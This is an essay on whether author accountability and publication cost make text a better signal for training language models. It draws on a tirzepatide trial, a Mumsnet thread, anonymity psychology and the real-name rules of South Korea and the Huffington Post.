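# Author accountability and publication cost as signals of text quality for training language models

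## The proposal and the ideas it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text, much of it from the web. Its developers decide which documents to include and how much each one counts. They could consider whether a document's author would have to answer for it, and whether the author had to spend or risk something to publish it. The proposal is that text meeting either condition is on average more careful and more honest, and that a model trained on more of it would behave better. Researchers have studied parts of this idea separately, but no known experiment tests the whole idea.

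### Two texts about one drug

Tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Mounjaro, is a weekly injection for diabetes and weight loss. Suppose someone asks a model whether the drug can make a person feel cold.

One relevant document is a signed journal article, *Tirzepatide after intensive lifestyle intervention in adults with overweight or obesity* (Wadden, Chao and colleagues, 2023), which reported the SURMOUNT-3 trial. Twelve people signed it, some of them employees of Eli Lilly. They randomly assigned 579 adults at 62 research centres to tirzepatide or a placebo for 72 weeks, and neither the participants nor the investigators knew who was getting which. Nausea affected 39.7% of the people on the drug and 14.0% of those on placebo, and fatigue affected 7.0% and 3.1%. Feeling cold is not in the table of side effects, but the table's list of common events includes only those that affected at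 least 5% of either group, which for the tirzepatide group means at least 15 of 287 people. A dozen participants could therefore have felt cold without it appearing in that list.

The other document is a thread on Mumsnet, a British parenting forum. In *So very cold*, ItsLikeClimbingAMounjaro (2025) wrote after five weeks of treatment, "I'm cold all the time. I'm not a cold person." The first reply came six minutes later, and 17 had arrived within a day. Most people who replied had noticed the same thing, though at least one had not. They disagreed about why: some blamed eating too little, others the loss of insulating fat, and one the drug's action on the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control body temperature. Someone who was losing only about a pound a week answered that fast weight loss could not explain their case. Mumsnet warns in a notice above the thread that it has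 not checked anybody's qualifications.

On the question of how much weight people lose, a model should trust the article and ignore the thread, since a forum has no placebo group. On the question about cold, the thread contains information that the article lacks, and later work gave it some support. In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) analysed 410,198 Reddit posts that mention tirzepatide or the related drug semaglutide. They found 29,172 users who reported taking one of the drugs and having at least one side effect. Of these, 332 (1.1%) mentioned chills and 183 (0.6%) mentioned feeling cold, and the researchers flagged temperature complaints as a possible effect that trials had not recognised. In Penn Engineering's announcement of the study, *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects*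 (2026), co-author Jena Shaw Tronieri pointed to the hypothalamus, which a pseudonymous Mumsnet user had named eleven months earlier, as a reason to look further.

This doesn't prove that tirzepatide makes people cold. Sehgal and colleagues stress that people with distressing symptoms may be more likely to post, and that weight loss itself could be the cause. The 0.6% is a share of people who complained about something, so it can't be used as a share of patients.

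Antidepressants offer an older example of the same pattern, with more at stake. In *Antidepressant withdrawal*, Hengartner, Davies and Read (2019) argue that the dominant medical view, that withdrawal is mostly mild and ends by itself within one or two weeks, was wrong for years. The first systematic review came almost two decades after the main modern class of these drugs went on sale, and they say the thousands of testimonies in online forums agree closely with the current scientific literature. They are not neutral, since their affiliations include a parliamentary group on prescribed drug dependence and an institute for psychiatric drug withdrawal. Yet the forums could not show how common the problem is. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* cites analyses of online self-reports in which symptoms lasted 2.5 years or 37 months on average, but the review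 found only one study that measured prevalence, which reported 3 patients out of 20 at a single Italian clinic.

Current models already respond to the source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 freely downloadable models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things. They credited each fact to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured facts credited to governments and newspapers over those credited to private individuals and social-media users, although repeating the claim from the less favoured source could reverse the preference. Such a preference is useful when two sources contradict each other. The trial report and the Mumsnet thread don't contradict each other, but their writers were in a position to notice different things, and ranking the sources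 doesn't help with that.

### How a model learns from text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly after each error. A large collection of text may contain trillions of tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, from a forum argument to a clinical report. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with behaviour the developers have chosen, for instance by training it on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better.

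Before pretraining, developers usually run a quality filter, a program that scores documents and selects which ones enter the training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses a common method to build these filters. It labels reference text presumed to be good, such as Wikipedia, as positive and ordinary web pages as negative, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Pages that resemble the reference text score well. A filter of this kind uses only the words on the page, so it has no information about whether the author had a reputation to lose.

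Developers could supply that information in other ways. They could use provenance weighting, which makes a document count for more or less in training depending on who published it and how. They could also add source labels, such as the web address, to the text so that the model can learn what kinds of writing come from where.

### Accountability and publication cost

Accountability is the chance that an author will face consequences for what a text says, whether to reputation, job or legal position. Publication cost is the money, effort, delay or risk of rejection that an author must accept to publish a text. The SURMOUNT-3 article has plenty of both, while the Mumsnet post has little of either. The article's authors enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published in October 2023, and the work involved ethics boards, an outside committee to judge deaths and heart attacks, and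 a journal's reviewers.

Author accountability and publication cost often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who posts a remark on social media under her own name may lose her job over it, though the post takes half a minute. A company that buys an advertisement through a front group spends a lot of money, and readers may never learn who is responsible. If accountability is the signal of quality, the doctor's post is the better training text, whereas publication cost would favor the advertisement. A study that compares journals with forums can't separate the two signals, because journals and forums differ in both.

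Names are also a poor guide to accountability. Some authors are traceable, meaning that a site's operator or the state can identify them whether or not readers can, so they may still face legal action. Others use a durable pseudonym, an invented name that is hard to replace and can therefore gain and lose a reputation. Several users in the Mumsnet thread seem to have picked their names for the subject (one, Fffreeeeezing, says there is a reason for the username), and a name like that probably has little reputation to lose.

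Under this definition of accountability, an author can face consequences for what a text says whether or not it is false. This is a problem for the proposal, because an employee who publishes an unwelcome truth about the employer's product can suffer as much as one who publishes a lie, or more. Accountability should make text more truthful where authors are punished for lying, but more cautious and less informative where they are punished for causing embarrassment.

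### Five meanings of quality

"Better text" can mean at least five things. Civility is politeness towards others. Care is the effort an author puts into getting a text right. Accuracy is agreement with the facts. Honesty means that authors believe what they write and do not try to mislead. Candour is saying what one really thinks or has done, even when saying it is embarrassing or dangerous.

These qualities don't always occur together, since a careful author can be wrong and a polite one can lie. The Mumsnet thread is civil and candid (one user admits to a rash from overusing a hot-water bottle), but it took little care to write and its accuracy is uncertain. A press release may be the opposite on nearly every count.

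Most studies of anonymity measure only civility, because researchers can count insults in a comment section but can't judge honesty without knowing what the author believed. If a study finds that people write more politely under their real names, that may not be evidence about whether they write more truthfully, and they could have become less candid.

Engineers who build training collections mean something different again. The framework in *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) has eleven dimensions in four groups: language, knowledge, difficulty of comprehension, and factual correctness and completeness. That covers accuracy and perhaps some care. Honesty and candour are absent from the four groups. In *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), quality shrinks to a single number, Q, which equals 1 for fully clean and representative data. The proposed formula for a model's loss, its average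 error at predicting text, is

L(N, D, Q) = A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ) + E

where N is the size of the model, D the amount of data, and the remaining letters are constants to fit by experiment. The middle term is the same as B / (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so lowering the quality has exactly the effect of having less data. This is a reasonable way to think about garbled or unrepresentative text. A fluent, well-formatted lie is another matter, because a model can learn to predict it perfectly well.

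Early developers used signals related to accountability and cost, often without explaining what they meant by quality. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2 from pages linked in Reddit submissions with at least three upvotes. For GPT-3, it trained a filter with that collection, Wikipedia and books as positive examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *AboutMe* (2024) lists a filter used for Meta's LLaMA that favored pages like those cited in Wikipedia articles. These signals are mixed evidence of accountability and cost. A printed book has usually gone through a publisher, but one widely used early collection consisted of 7,185 self-published novels. Upvotes don't require the author to spend anything or anyone to give their name.

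Testing can show how much of the five meanings such a filter captures. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested one of them by rebuilding the GPT-3 filter and scoring about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a bad one. The filter had learned what news looks like but not which news is true, as its scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. It did favour writing from wealthier and more urban places.

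### Changed behaviour and changed authors

Suppose Mumsnet began to require real names, and its threads about weight-loss drugs became more sober. This could happen in two ways. The same people might write more carefully under the new rule, which is a behaviour effect. Or the people who post about their rashes might leave, and those who remain might always have written soberly. This is a selection effect, in which the rule changes who writes but not how each person writes.

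A lawmaker who wants to improve public conversation needs the behaviour effect, because if abusive users merely move to another site, the law improves one site at the expense of another. A data curator chooses training text from documents that already exist. Evidence that text from one source is more careful can therefore be useful to the curator whether the rule made its authors more careful or only attracted careful ones.

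But selection can also hide a loss. When a rule drives someone away, the curator sees a cleaner collection, but the post that person would have written is never created, and later weighting can't recover it.

### From the author to the model

The proposal aims to make models better aligned, which here means that they are truthful, do not manipulate people, and follow the legitimate intentions of their developers and users. Training on accountable or costly text seems more likely to improve truthfulness than the other two qualities. Advertising copy and election manifestos, for example, are often signed and expensive, but their purpose is to persuade people.

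For the proposal to work, four things must hold:

1. The conditions under which people write change the text, through behaviour or selection.
2. The source of a document reveals those conditions well enough to act on.
3. Training passes the difference in the text on to the model.
4. The gain exceeds what the model loses when other text counts for less.

The proposal fails if any one of the ideas it needs is wrong. Research on anonymity and peer review is relevant to the first idea, but it can't by itself establish anything about models. A more practical problem is that a text's source may not reveal the conditions under which it was published, because a newspaper's web address may cover both a reporter's signed investigation and the anonymous comments below it.

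The most relevant experiment so far on whether training passes on such differences used a different kind of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying only the material about AI systems. Giving more weight to positive material about AI improved the models' scores on a test of alignment, and the influence of pretraining remained after post-training. So pretraining text can shape how a model later behaves. But the connection here was fairly direct, because the texts were about AI and the models were answering as AI assistants. If a carefully edited book on drainage improves a model's honesty at all, it would have to do so less directly.

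*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filtering to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a small "golden" subset, which lacks diversity. Applied to accountability, this advice would favour discarding anonymous spam over keeping only text that an editor has approved. In the drug example, a developer who trained on journals alone would have the SURMOUNT-3 table, with its 5% cutoff, but no Mumsnet thread.

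## What anonymity does to how people write

The proposal can work only if the conditions under which people write affect the text. Psychologists have mostly tested this by hiding people's names or faces to remove accountability. They have studied rudeness and, in some cases, candour, but very rarely whether people get things right.

### Online disinhibition

People say things online that they would keep to themselves in person, and researchers call this the online disinhibition effect. The psychologist John Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, traced it to six causes:

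- Dissociative anonymity: readers can't connect a post to the rest of the author's life, so the author can treat it as not quite their own act.
- Invisibility: the author sees no frowns or bored expressions, even if everyone involved knows everyone else's name.
- Asynchronicity: a reply may take hours or months, so the author doesn't have to cope with an immediate reaction.
- Solipsistic introjection: people give the other person an imagined voice, and the exchange starts to feel like talking to themselves.
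- Dissociative imagination: online life feels like a game whose rules stop applying when the computer is off.
- Minimised status and authority: nobody can see a uniform or a large office, so people talk as they would to equals.

By 2016, Suler's list of causes of online disinhibition had grown from six to eight (Suler, 2016, *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later*). Of the original six, only anonymity and the loss of status depend much on whether readers know who the author is. Invisibility and delay apply just as much to a signed email, so a site that starts requiring names leaves most of the causes in place.

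Suler divides the results into benign disinhibition, such as confiding a fear or helping a stranger, and toxic disinhibition, such as abuse and threats. The Mumsnet user who admitted to a rash from a hot-water bottle would be a benign case. Some cases can be hard to classify, such as when someone tells a stranger a secret and later regrets it. Suler also rejects the idea that going online reveals a person's "true self". If a man keeps his temper at work and loses it online, his restraint is as much a part of him as his anger, so anonymous posts don't simply record what people really think.

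Suler's article was a clinician's synthesis and contained no experiment. Wen and Miura (2023), in *Online Disinhibition*, complain that later researchers have used the term variously for a feature of the internet, a state of mind and a kind of behaviour. One questionnaire includes an item on whether the internet's anonymity makes it easier to express true feelings, so anyone who agrees has endorsed both the cause and the effect. Wen and Miura also point out that few people misbehave. In a Japanese survey of 19,992 people, only 303 (1.5%) had taken part in flaming, meaning a burst of abuse at a person or organisation. If being online weakens everyone's restraint, something else has to explain why the other 98.5% don't take part.

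Wen and Miura (2025) argue in *Online disinhibition is not a master key* that motive matters, and they tested this on 425 Japanese internet users. Participants read an invented political thread in which one reply attacked the government in extreme language, rated how far they agreed with that reply, and could then click "Like" on it. Agreement raised the odds of a click far more than a disinhibited state of mind did (odds ratios 10.54 and 2.15). Clicking a button is very different from writing a post. But if disinhibition mostly lets people do what they already wanted to do, the tone of an anonymous board depends heavily on who chooses to use it, which is a selection effect.

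### Two theories of anonymous groups

Suler's account is about individuals, but much online writing happens in front of a group. The two main theories of what anonymity does to groups differ on whether it weakens or strengthens social norms.

Deindividuation theory goes back to Gustave Le Bon's nineteenth-century work on crowds. According to *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017), Festinger and colleagues coined the term in 1952 for people who act in a group without seeing themselves as individuals. In 1969, Zimbardo named anonymity as one of several causes of deindividuation. People in this state watch themselves less and care less about how others judge them, so they act on impulses they normally hold back.

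The rival theory is the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which Huang and Li (2016) describe in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*. It holds that everyone has a personal identity and several group identities, such as a school or an organisation. According to SIDE, hiding the personal details that set members apart makes the group identity more prominent, so people still restrain themselves, but they follow that group's norms more closely.

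Suppose two message boards stop showing names. Members of one admire a good insult, while members of the other expect a source for every claim and correct each other's dates. Under deindividuation theory, both boards get worse, because insults multiply on the hostile board and people on the scholarly one stop checking claims and start sneering. Under SIDE, the hostile board gets nastier but the scholarly board gets more scrupulous. Since both theories predict that the hostile board gets worse, studying that board alone can't distinguish between them.

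SIDE's prediction holds only if people think of themselves as members of the group. Someone who visits a forum once to ask about a side effect may not care about its customs.

If deindividuation theory were right, a developer choosing training data could reasonably rate anonymous text lower wherever it appeared, but if SIDE were right, the developer would first have to find out what each board's users admire.

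### Hoods, webcams and photographs

The early experiments measured aggression with fake electric shocks. Zimbardo dressed some female students in lab coats and masks and gave others large name tags, and the masked students held the shock button down for longer. Huang and Li recount that among Belgian soldiers, the identifiable men gave longer shocks instead. In 1979 Johnson and Downing dressed students either as nurses or in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and the students dressed as nurses gave weaker shocks. Johnson and Downing suggested that anonymous people follow whatever cues are present, and that Zimbardo's costumes may have been cues for aggression.

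Another shock experiment came closer to testing accountability itself. According to Vilanova and colleagues, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers told some of their 48 male students in 1982 that the researchers could monitor their shock levels and that they would meet the victim afterwards to discuss them. They told the others that nobody would record the levels and that they would not meet the victim. The accountable students were less aggressive. Prentice-Dunn and Rogers thought the unaccountable students had considered the consequences of aggression and concluded that they would face few, rather than losing their self-awareness as deindividuation theory claims. This supports the proposal better than either theory of groups does, although pressing a button is not much like writing.

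Postmes and Spears pooled the deindividuation experiments in 1998. Vilanova and colleagues report that anonymity among group members had only small and inconsistent effects on antinormative behaviour (behaviour that breaks general social rules), while anonymity towards people outside the group consistently increased it. Deindividuating conditions were also strongly linked to obeying the norms of the immediate situation, as SIDE predicts. A byline identifies an author to both audiences. If these results carry over to writing, whether an employer or a court knows the author's name matters more than whether fellow posters do.

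Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, studied the question in online chat. They expected anonymity to have the strongest effect on hostility. In their experiment, 142 students from two Israeli institutions discussed a dilemma in pairs, under eight combinations of three conditions: whether partners had shared identifying details, whether they could see each other by webcam, and whether close-up cameras kept them in eye contact. Lack of eye contact had a significant effect by itself, but anonymity only did so in interaction with eye contact. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when the cameras didn't show their eyes.

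Lapidot-Lefler and Barak concluded that researchers had given anonymity too much attention, but about 18 people per combination of conditions is weak evidence for that. The "identified" students had only shared some details with a stranger, so they had little to lose in any condition. Eye contact also can't help anyone choose training data, because neither the doctors who wrote up the tirzepatide trial nor the people on Mumsnet could see their readers' eyes.

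SIDE is mainly about conformity, so its supporters measured that instead. In *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) put 75 undergraduates into 21 small groups. The students first unscrambled sentences full of words about either efficiency or helping people, to plant a norm without their noticing. Each group then spent 15 minutes discussing by computer how an overstretched hospital should cope. All the groups used plain user names made of a letter and a digit, but half also saw photographs of their members. Only the groups without photographs proposed solutions that fitted the planted norm. In a second study, the norm spread to members who hadn't received the priming, again only in anonymous groups. These results call for some caution, because other laboratories have since failed to reproduce several well-known findings that relied on this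 kind of priming.

Huang and Li pooled 23 results from 13 journal articles, covering 2,042 people. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity to group norms was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24), which means anonymity accounted for less than 3% of the variation in conformity. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, and sampling error explained only about a quarter of the variance among them. The average correlation was 0.22 in studies where participants knew that another group existed, and 0.10 where there was no other group.

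The type of anonymity made a bigger difference. The correlation was 0.33 when members couldn't see each other's pictures, but only 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they lacked personal information about each other, such as hobbies. This weakens the case for applying SIDE to training data, because a missing byline seems more like missing personal information than like a missing photograph. Huang and Li warn that six results are too few to be conclusive. Four of the 13 articles have Postmes or Spears, who helped develop SIDE, as a co-author.

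On the scholarly board, removing names might therefore make posts slightly more scholarly or have no effect. Neither outcome fits the idea that anonymity degrades text wherever it occurs. Researchers in the SIDE tradition, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, attribute the behaviour of bad groups to bad group norms, not to a fault common to all groups.

Recent survey evidence is less favourable to anonymity. Ma and Zhang, in *Online Media Characteristics of Cyberbullying*, pooled 97 studies published between 2004 and 2025, with 248,316 participants. Of the six features of media use they compared, believing oneself to be anonymous was the most strongly associated with bullying others. But this correlation doesn't show how much anonymity changes behaviour, because people who already intend to bully have a reason to look for places where nobody knows them.

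Other recent work suggests that people can lose restraint without being anonymous. *Explicating the Online Disinhibition Effect* (2025), a conference paper on 6,031 German social-media users, confirmed a disinhibition effect on sites with little anonymity, for both toxic and benign behaviour. On highly anonymous sites, something other than the feeling of disinhibition drove the toxic behaviour. *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation are more likely to engage in cyberbullying perpetration* found that toxic disinhibition strengthened the link between an angry temperament and cyberbullying in China, even though the country's real-name system makes users traceable.

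### Confessing and cheating

The closest thing to honesty that researchers have measured often is self-disclosure, or how much people reveal about themselves.

Anonymous people seem to reveal slightly more about themselves. Wen and Miura (2023) cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Clark-Gordon and colleagues, which pooled 14 studies and found an average correlation of .184 between anonymity and self-disclosure. The results varied widely, and some correlations were negative. Neither the type of anonymity nor how disclosure was measured explained the variation. In one study that Wen and Miura describe, bloggers who posted a picture of themselves disclosed more than those who didn't. Perhaps people who like talking about themselves also like showing their faces, which would be another selection effect.

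Survey researchers care about anonymity because they need people to admit to things like drug use. People report sensitive matters more often on a questionnaire they fill in themselves than to an interviewer, according to *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak describe a 2003 study by Tourangeau and colleagues in which adding the researcher's picture to an online survey made respondents less willing to answer sensitive questions. But they also describe a 2005 study by Mühlenfeld that asked students about masturbation and shoplifting and found no difference between an online questionnaire and a two-way video call.

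Some participants in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* explained their behaviour. One said, "I have nothing to hide when I am anonymous." Another held back on a question about guilt because they knew people at the university running the study, including the person they felt guilty about. Leaving out their name wouldn't have helped, since the story itself could identify them. Someone who posts on a forum about an unusual illness or a feud at work takes the same risk.

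How people are asked may matter more than whether they answer anonymously. *Increasing disclosure of school-related gender-based violence* compared methods of asking in four studies, all of which let children answer anonymously. The amount of violence the children disclosed still differed between methods, by 6% in one case and more than 500% in another.

Survey researchers often assume that answers are more honest when more people admit to something. That is reasonable for shoplifting, because few people would confess to a theft they hadn't committed. The assumption is less safe on a forum, where a dramatic story attracts sympathy and replies.

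Anonymity also makes cheating easier. PsyBlog's *Deindividuation In Psychology* describes a Halloween experiment in which the host told trick-or-treating children to take one candy bar each and leave a bowl of coins alone. She then watched through a peephole from another room. PsyPost reports that the children who went first were more likely to steal if they were anonymous or in a group, and that most of the others copied the first child.

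The confessions and the stolen sweets are consistent with each other. An anonymous author has less to fear from telling either an embarrassing truth or a lie, so much depends on what the author stands to gain. A Mumsnet user who reports feeling cold would gain little by making it up, but someone selling a rival drug could post in the same thread and might gain a lot from lying.

### Preference falsification

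Accountability can also make people less honest. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes one form of this, preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want or believe because they expect others to punish them for telling the truth. In his model, a speaker weighs the effect of speaking on the outcome, the rewards and punishments from other people, and the satisfaction of saying what one believes. One speaker among millions barely affects the outcome, so the speaker mainly weighs reputation against self-expression, and people with more to lose have more reason to pretend.

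This kind of silence can sustain itself. Suppose ten engineers all privately think their company's product is unsafe. The two boldest would each say so once one colleague had, the third would need two colleagues to have spoken, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need nine. Nobody goes first, so all ten sign reports calling the product safe. If one of the two boldest becomes willing to speak alone, the other follows, and each engineer who speaks prompts the next until all ten have spoken, though hardly anyone's private opinion has changed. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

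A model trained before the first engineer spoke would learn from ten signed reports that the product is safe. Provenance weighting would make this worse if it gave the reports extra weight for being signed. It would also count them as ten independent judgments, when the same fear shaped all ten. An anonymous post by one of the engineers could be the only accurate document in the collection.

Some of the experimental literature fits Kuran's account. Huang and Li cite a 1955 study by Deutsch and Gerard, in which people who did not form a group were more swayed by others' opinions when they were identifiable. Suler observes that people are reluctant to say what they think in front of an authority for fear of disapproval and punishment. Postmes and colleagues argue that identifiable people may comply with the norms of a powerful group they don't belong to, to avoid punishment, without accepting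 those norms, while anonymous members of a group they identify with may sincerely adopt its view. Both kinds of pressure make text more uniform, but only those complying from fear write what they don't believe.

A developer can't work out from this how much signed text is insincere. The amount presumably varies a great deal by subject, since people face no social pressure to misstate the boiling point of water. The risk is greatest where an author's employer, government or profession has a strong interest in what the author says.

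### What names do to the five kinds of quality

Attaching names to text probably makes it more civil when the names identify writers to people with some power over them, but seems to do little when they only tell one stranger a few facts about another. Studies of South Korea's real-name law and the Huffington Post's comment rules test this under more natural conditions than laboratory experiments.

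Attaching names to writing harms its candour more than any other quality. The average effect in the self-disclosure studies is small, but Kuran's reasoning suggests that the losses should be concentrated in subjects where telling the truth can hurt the writer, which are often the subjects where readers most need the truth.

Anonymity could make authors more honest or less, depending on whether the people around them would welcome a lie or punish it. Any average difference in honesty between anonymous and signed text therefore depends on the mix of subjects in a collection as much as on its authors.

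These experiments provide almost no evidence about care or accuracy. Postmes and colleagues deliberately chose a hospital problem with no single correct answer, and Lapidot-Lefler and Barak measured hostility, so factual mistakes would not have affected either result. Authors who expect to answer for a text may plausibly check it more thoroughly, much as the students who expected to meet their victim were gentler. But the effect may not carry over, because checking a reference takes effort, unlike holding back from a shock button.

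The evidence also doesn't cover long-lived pseudonyms. The students in the hospital discussion kept their user names for only fifteen minutes, far too short a time to build a reputation they would worry about losing. Someone who has posted under one invented name for ten years may behave more like a named author than like those students, or may combine the students' candour with a named author's care.

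Researchers could test accuracy directly by asking people to write short answers to checkable questions, attaching real names to a random half, and measuring the errors and the time spent. Some of the questions should have answers that the writers' employers or friends would dislike. If names reduced errors on the neutral questions but increased them on the unwelcome ones, giving all signed text the same weight in training would be a mistake.

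## What happened when sites and states required names

Governments and companies have run rougher versions of that experiment by changing the identity rules of existing sites, which let researchers compare what people wrote before and after. These rules often had similar names, such as "real-name policy" or "verification", but they differed in what they revealed and to whom.

Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, separates three things that a rule about names can change:

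- Traceability is whether the site's operator or the state can identify the author. A credit card payment is traceable in this sense and a cash payment isn't.
- Durability is how hard it is to drop one name and take another.
- Connectedness is whether a person's words in one setting follow them into others, such as their job or family. The Chatham House Rule blocks this at meetings, since people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

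Moore argues that durability alone allows limited accountability, because other users can remind a commenter of what she claimed last week. Connectedness adds an audience of bosses, parents and friends, who can punish her for abuse but also for an unpopular opinion. Punishment for opinions is the pressure behind what Kuran calls preference falsification.

The cases below differ on all three dimensions:

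| Setting | Traceable | Durable name | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean portal's forum, from July 2007 | Yes, by law | Yes | No |
| Korean newspaper's forum, from July 2007 | Yes, by law | Yes | Yes |
| Huffington Post, until December 2013 | Sometimes | No | No |
| Huffington Post, December 2013 to June 2014 | Yes, through Facebook | Yes | If the user chose |
| Huffington Post, from June 2014 | Yes, through Facebook | Yes | Yes |
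| German petition site | Yes | Yes | If the signer chose |
| Economists' forum | Supposedly not | For one thread | No |

### South Korea's verification law

South Korea first required people to prove their identity on election forums in 2005. In July 2007 it extended the rule to 37 large websites, and in 2009 to 153. Users had to give the site their national identity number but could still post under a nickname. Anyone who committed libel online risked up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000). Korean law can treat even a true statement as defamation, so a traceable author had a reason to avoid accurate accusations as well as false ones.

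In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) compared two political forums covered by the law. A large portal's forum showed nicknames, and a newspaper's forum already showed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the previous summer as a comparison.

| Share of posts with swear words | Before | After |
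|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no new law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no new law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum but stayed about the same on the real-name forum, where the law required little change. Slanderous phrases, such as a vulgar name for the president, also fell on the nickname forum, from 31% of posts to about 28%, going by the paper's figures for each group of users, which don't match its printed total of 22.73%.

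The share of posts with swear words evidently varies a lot even without a new law. In the summer of 2006, with no new law, it fell by 1.7 percentage points on the real-name forum, more than the 1.45-point fall on the nickname forum in 2007. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the 2007 fall as evidence that traceability makes people more civil even when readers never see a real name.

It's also unclear how much the law changed for existing users. Most large Korean sites already checked identities when people signed up, and Cho and Kim mention in a footnote that existing subscribers had to do nothing more. If so, these users were already traceable before the law, though it may have reminded them of that.

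Over six months, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but the number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month. The forum's total number of posts more than doubled over the same period, in a year when South Korea elected a president in December. The share could have fallen through a selection effect, with politer newcomers joining and nobody changing how they wrote.

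Cho and Kim tried to settle this by following individuals, and their result contradicts their summary of the forum totals. In the totals, frequent users (those who posted more than 15 times a month) accounted for over half of the short-term fall in posts with swear words. But among people who had sworn in the month before the law, frequent users were 28 percentage points more likely to swear again than the 2006 comparison group, while people who had posted only once were 30 points less likely.

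The design of the comparison probably explains much of this. The regression compares each group of 2007 users with all the 2006 users together, instead of comparing frequent users with frequent users. Someone who posts fifty times has far more chances to swear than someone who posts once, so frequent users would look worse, and one-time users better, even if the law had done nothing. Without the split by posting frequency, 31.7% of the 199 people who had sworn before the law swore again in the following month, against 30.2% of 378 people a year earlier. That is no sign that the law changed behaviour, although this measure would miss someone who cut down from twenty insults to one.

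*The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) found swearing or name-calling in 18.1% of comments on news sites that verified users' identities, compared with 11.5% on sites that did not. This was the opposite of what the law's supporters had hoped for. The study covered 13,219 political comments on 26 sites during the two-week election campaign of April 2012, when the regulator had already announced the law's repeal and many sites had stopped verifying users.

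Cho and Kwon's comparison is weak evidence that verification makes people swear more. Only five of the 26 sites still complied, and 71 people wrote nearly half of the comments on those sites. Cho and Kwon treat compliance as if it were random, but each site chose whether to comply, and the sites that kept checking identities may already have had readers who swore more.

The same sites let people log in through a social-media account, which added connectedness by putting their profile picture beside the comment and linking to their profile. Abuse appeared in 10.7% of comments from linked accounts and 17.0% of the rest. Again, people chose for themselves, and anyone planning to post abuse had an obvious reason not to link an account. A few prolific users also strongly affected the raw percentages. One person without a linked account was abusive in 32 of 48 comments, while one with a linked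 account wrote 119 comments, none of them abusive. Among people who wrote three or fewer comments, the rates were practically identical (13.0% and 13.1%).

The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, reported that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%. If that means percentage points, the fall isn't much smaller than the one Cho and Kim found on the nickname forum. By December 2011 the regulator was planning to drop the law because it might chill free speech, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in August 2012. According to Cho and Kwon, the court reasoned that verifying users on a narrow range of websites could serve only a limited public interest, because people could now use mobile messaging and social networks instead.

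### The Huffington Post's three rules

The Huffington Post, an American news site, gives better evidence about individuals. Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily switch to another, and trolls ran multiple accounts. The site then began verifying accounts through Facebook but still let commenters display an invented name. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook, so they appeared under people's Facebook names and pictures, and sometimes on their Facebook pages too.

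Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, collected about 45 million comments from the three periods. Nobody can read that many, so they had a program score each one for "cognitive complexity", which is supposed to reflect how many sides of an issue a writer considers and how well the writer connects them. The program counts words of ten kinds and combines the counts:

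score = long words + causation + insight + discrepancy + inhibition + tentativeness + inclusion − exclusion − negation − certainty

Long words have six letters or more. "Because" counts towards causation, "believe" towards insight, "should" towards discrepancy and "perhaps" towards tentativeness, while "except" and "absolutely" lower the score. The formula expresses each count in standard deviations above or below the average, so a comment one standard deviation above average in causation words, and average in everything else, scores 1.

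To separate changes in how people wrote from changes in who commented, Moore and colleagues looked at the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change. These commenters' scores rose by 0.24 once names became durable, a modest but noticeable increase. For comparison, the researchers cite a gap of 0.32 between speakers from government and opposition parties in Swiss parliamentary debates.

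The departure of trolls can't directly explain the rise, because the same people appear on both sides of the comparison, but it could explain it indirectly. A commenter who no longer has fake accounts shouting at her may write more thoughtfully without feeling more accountable. According to one passage in the paper, the verification rule applied to new users. If existing users were exempt, their improvement would have to come from the change in who else was commenting.

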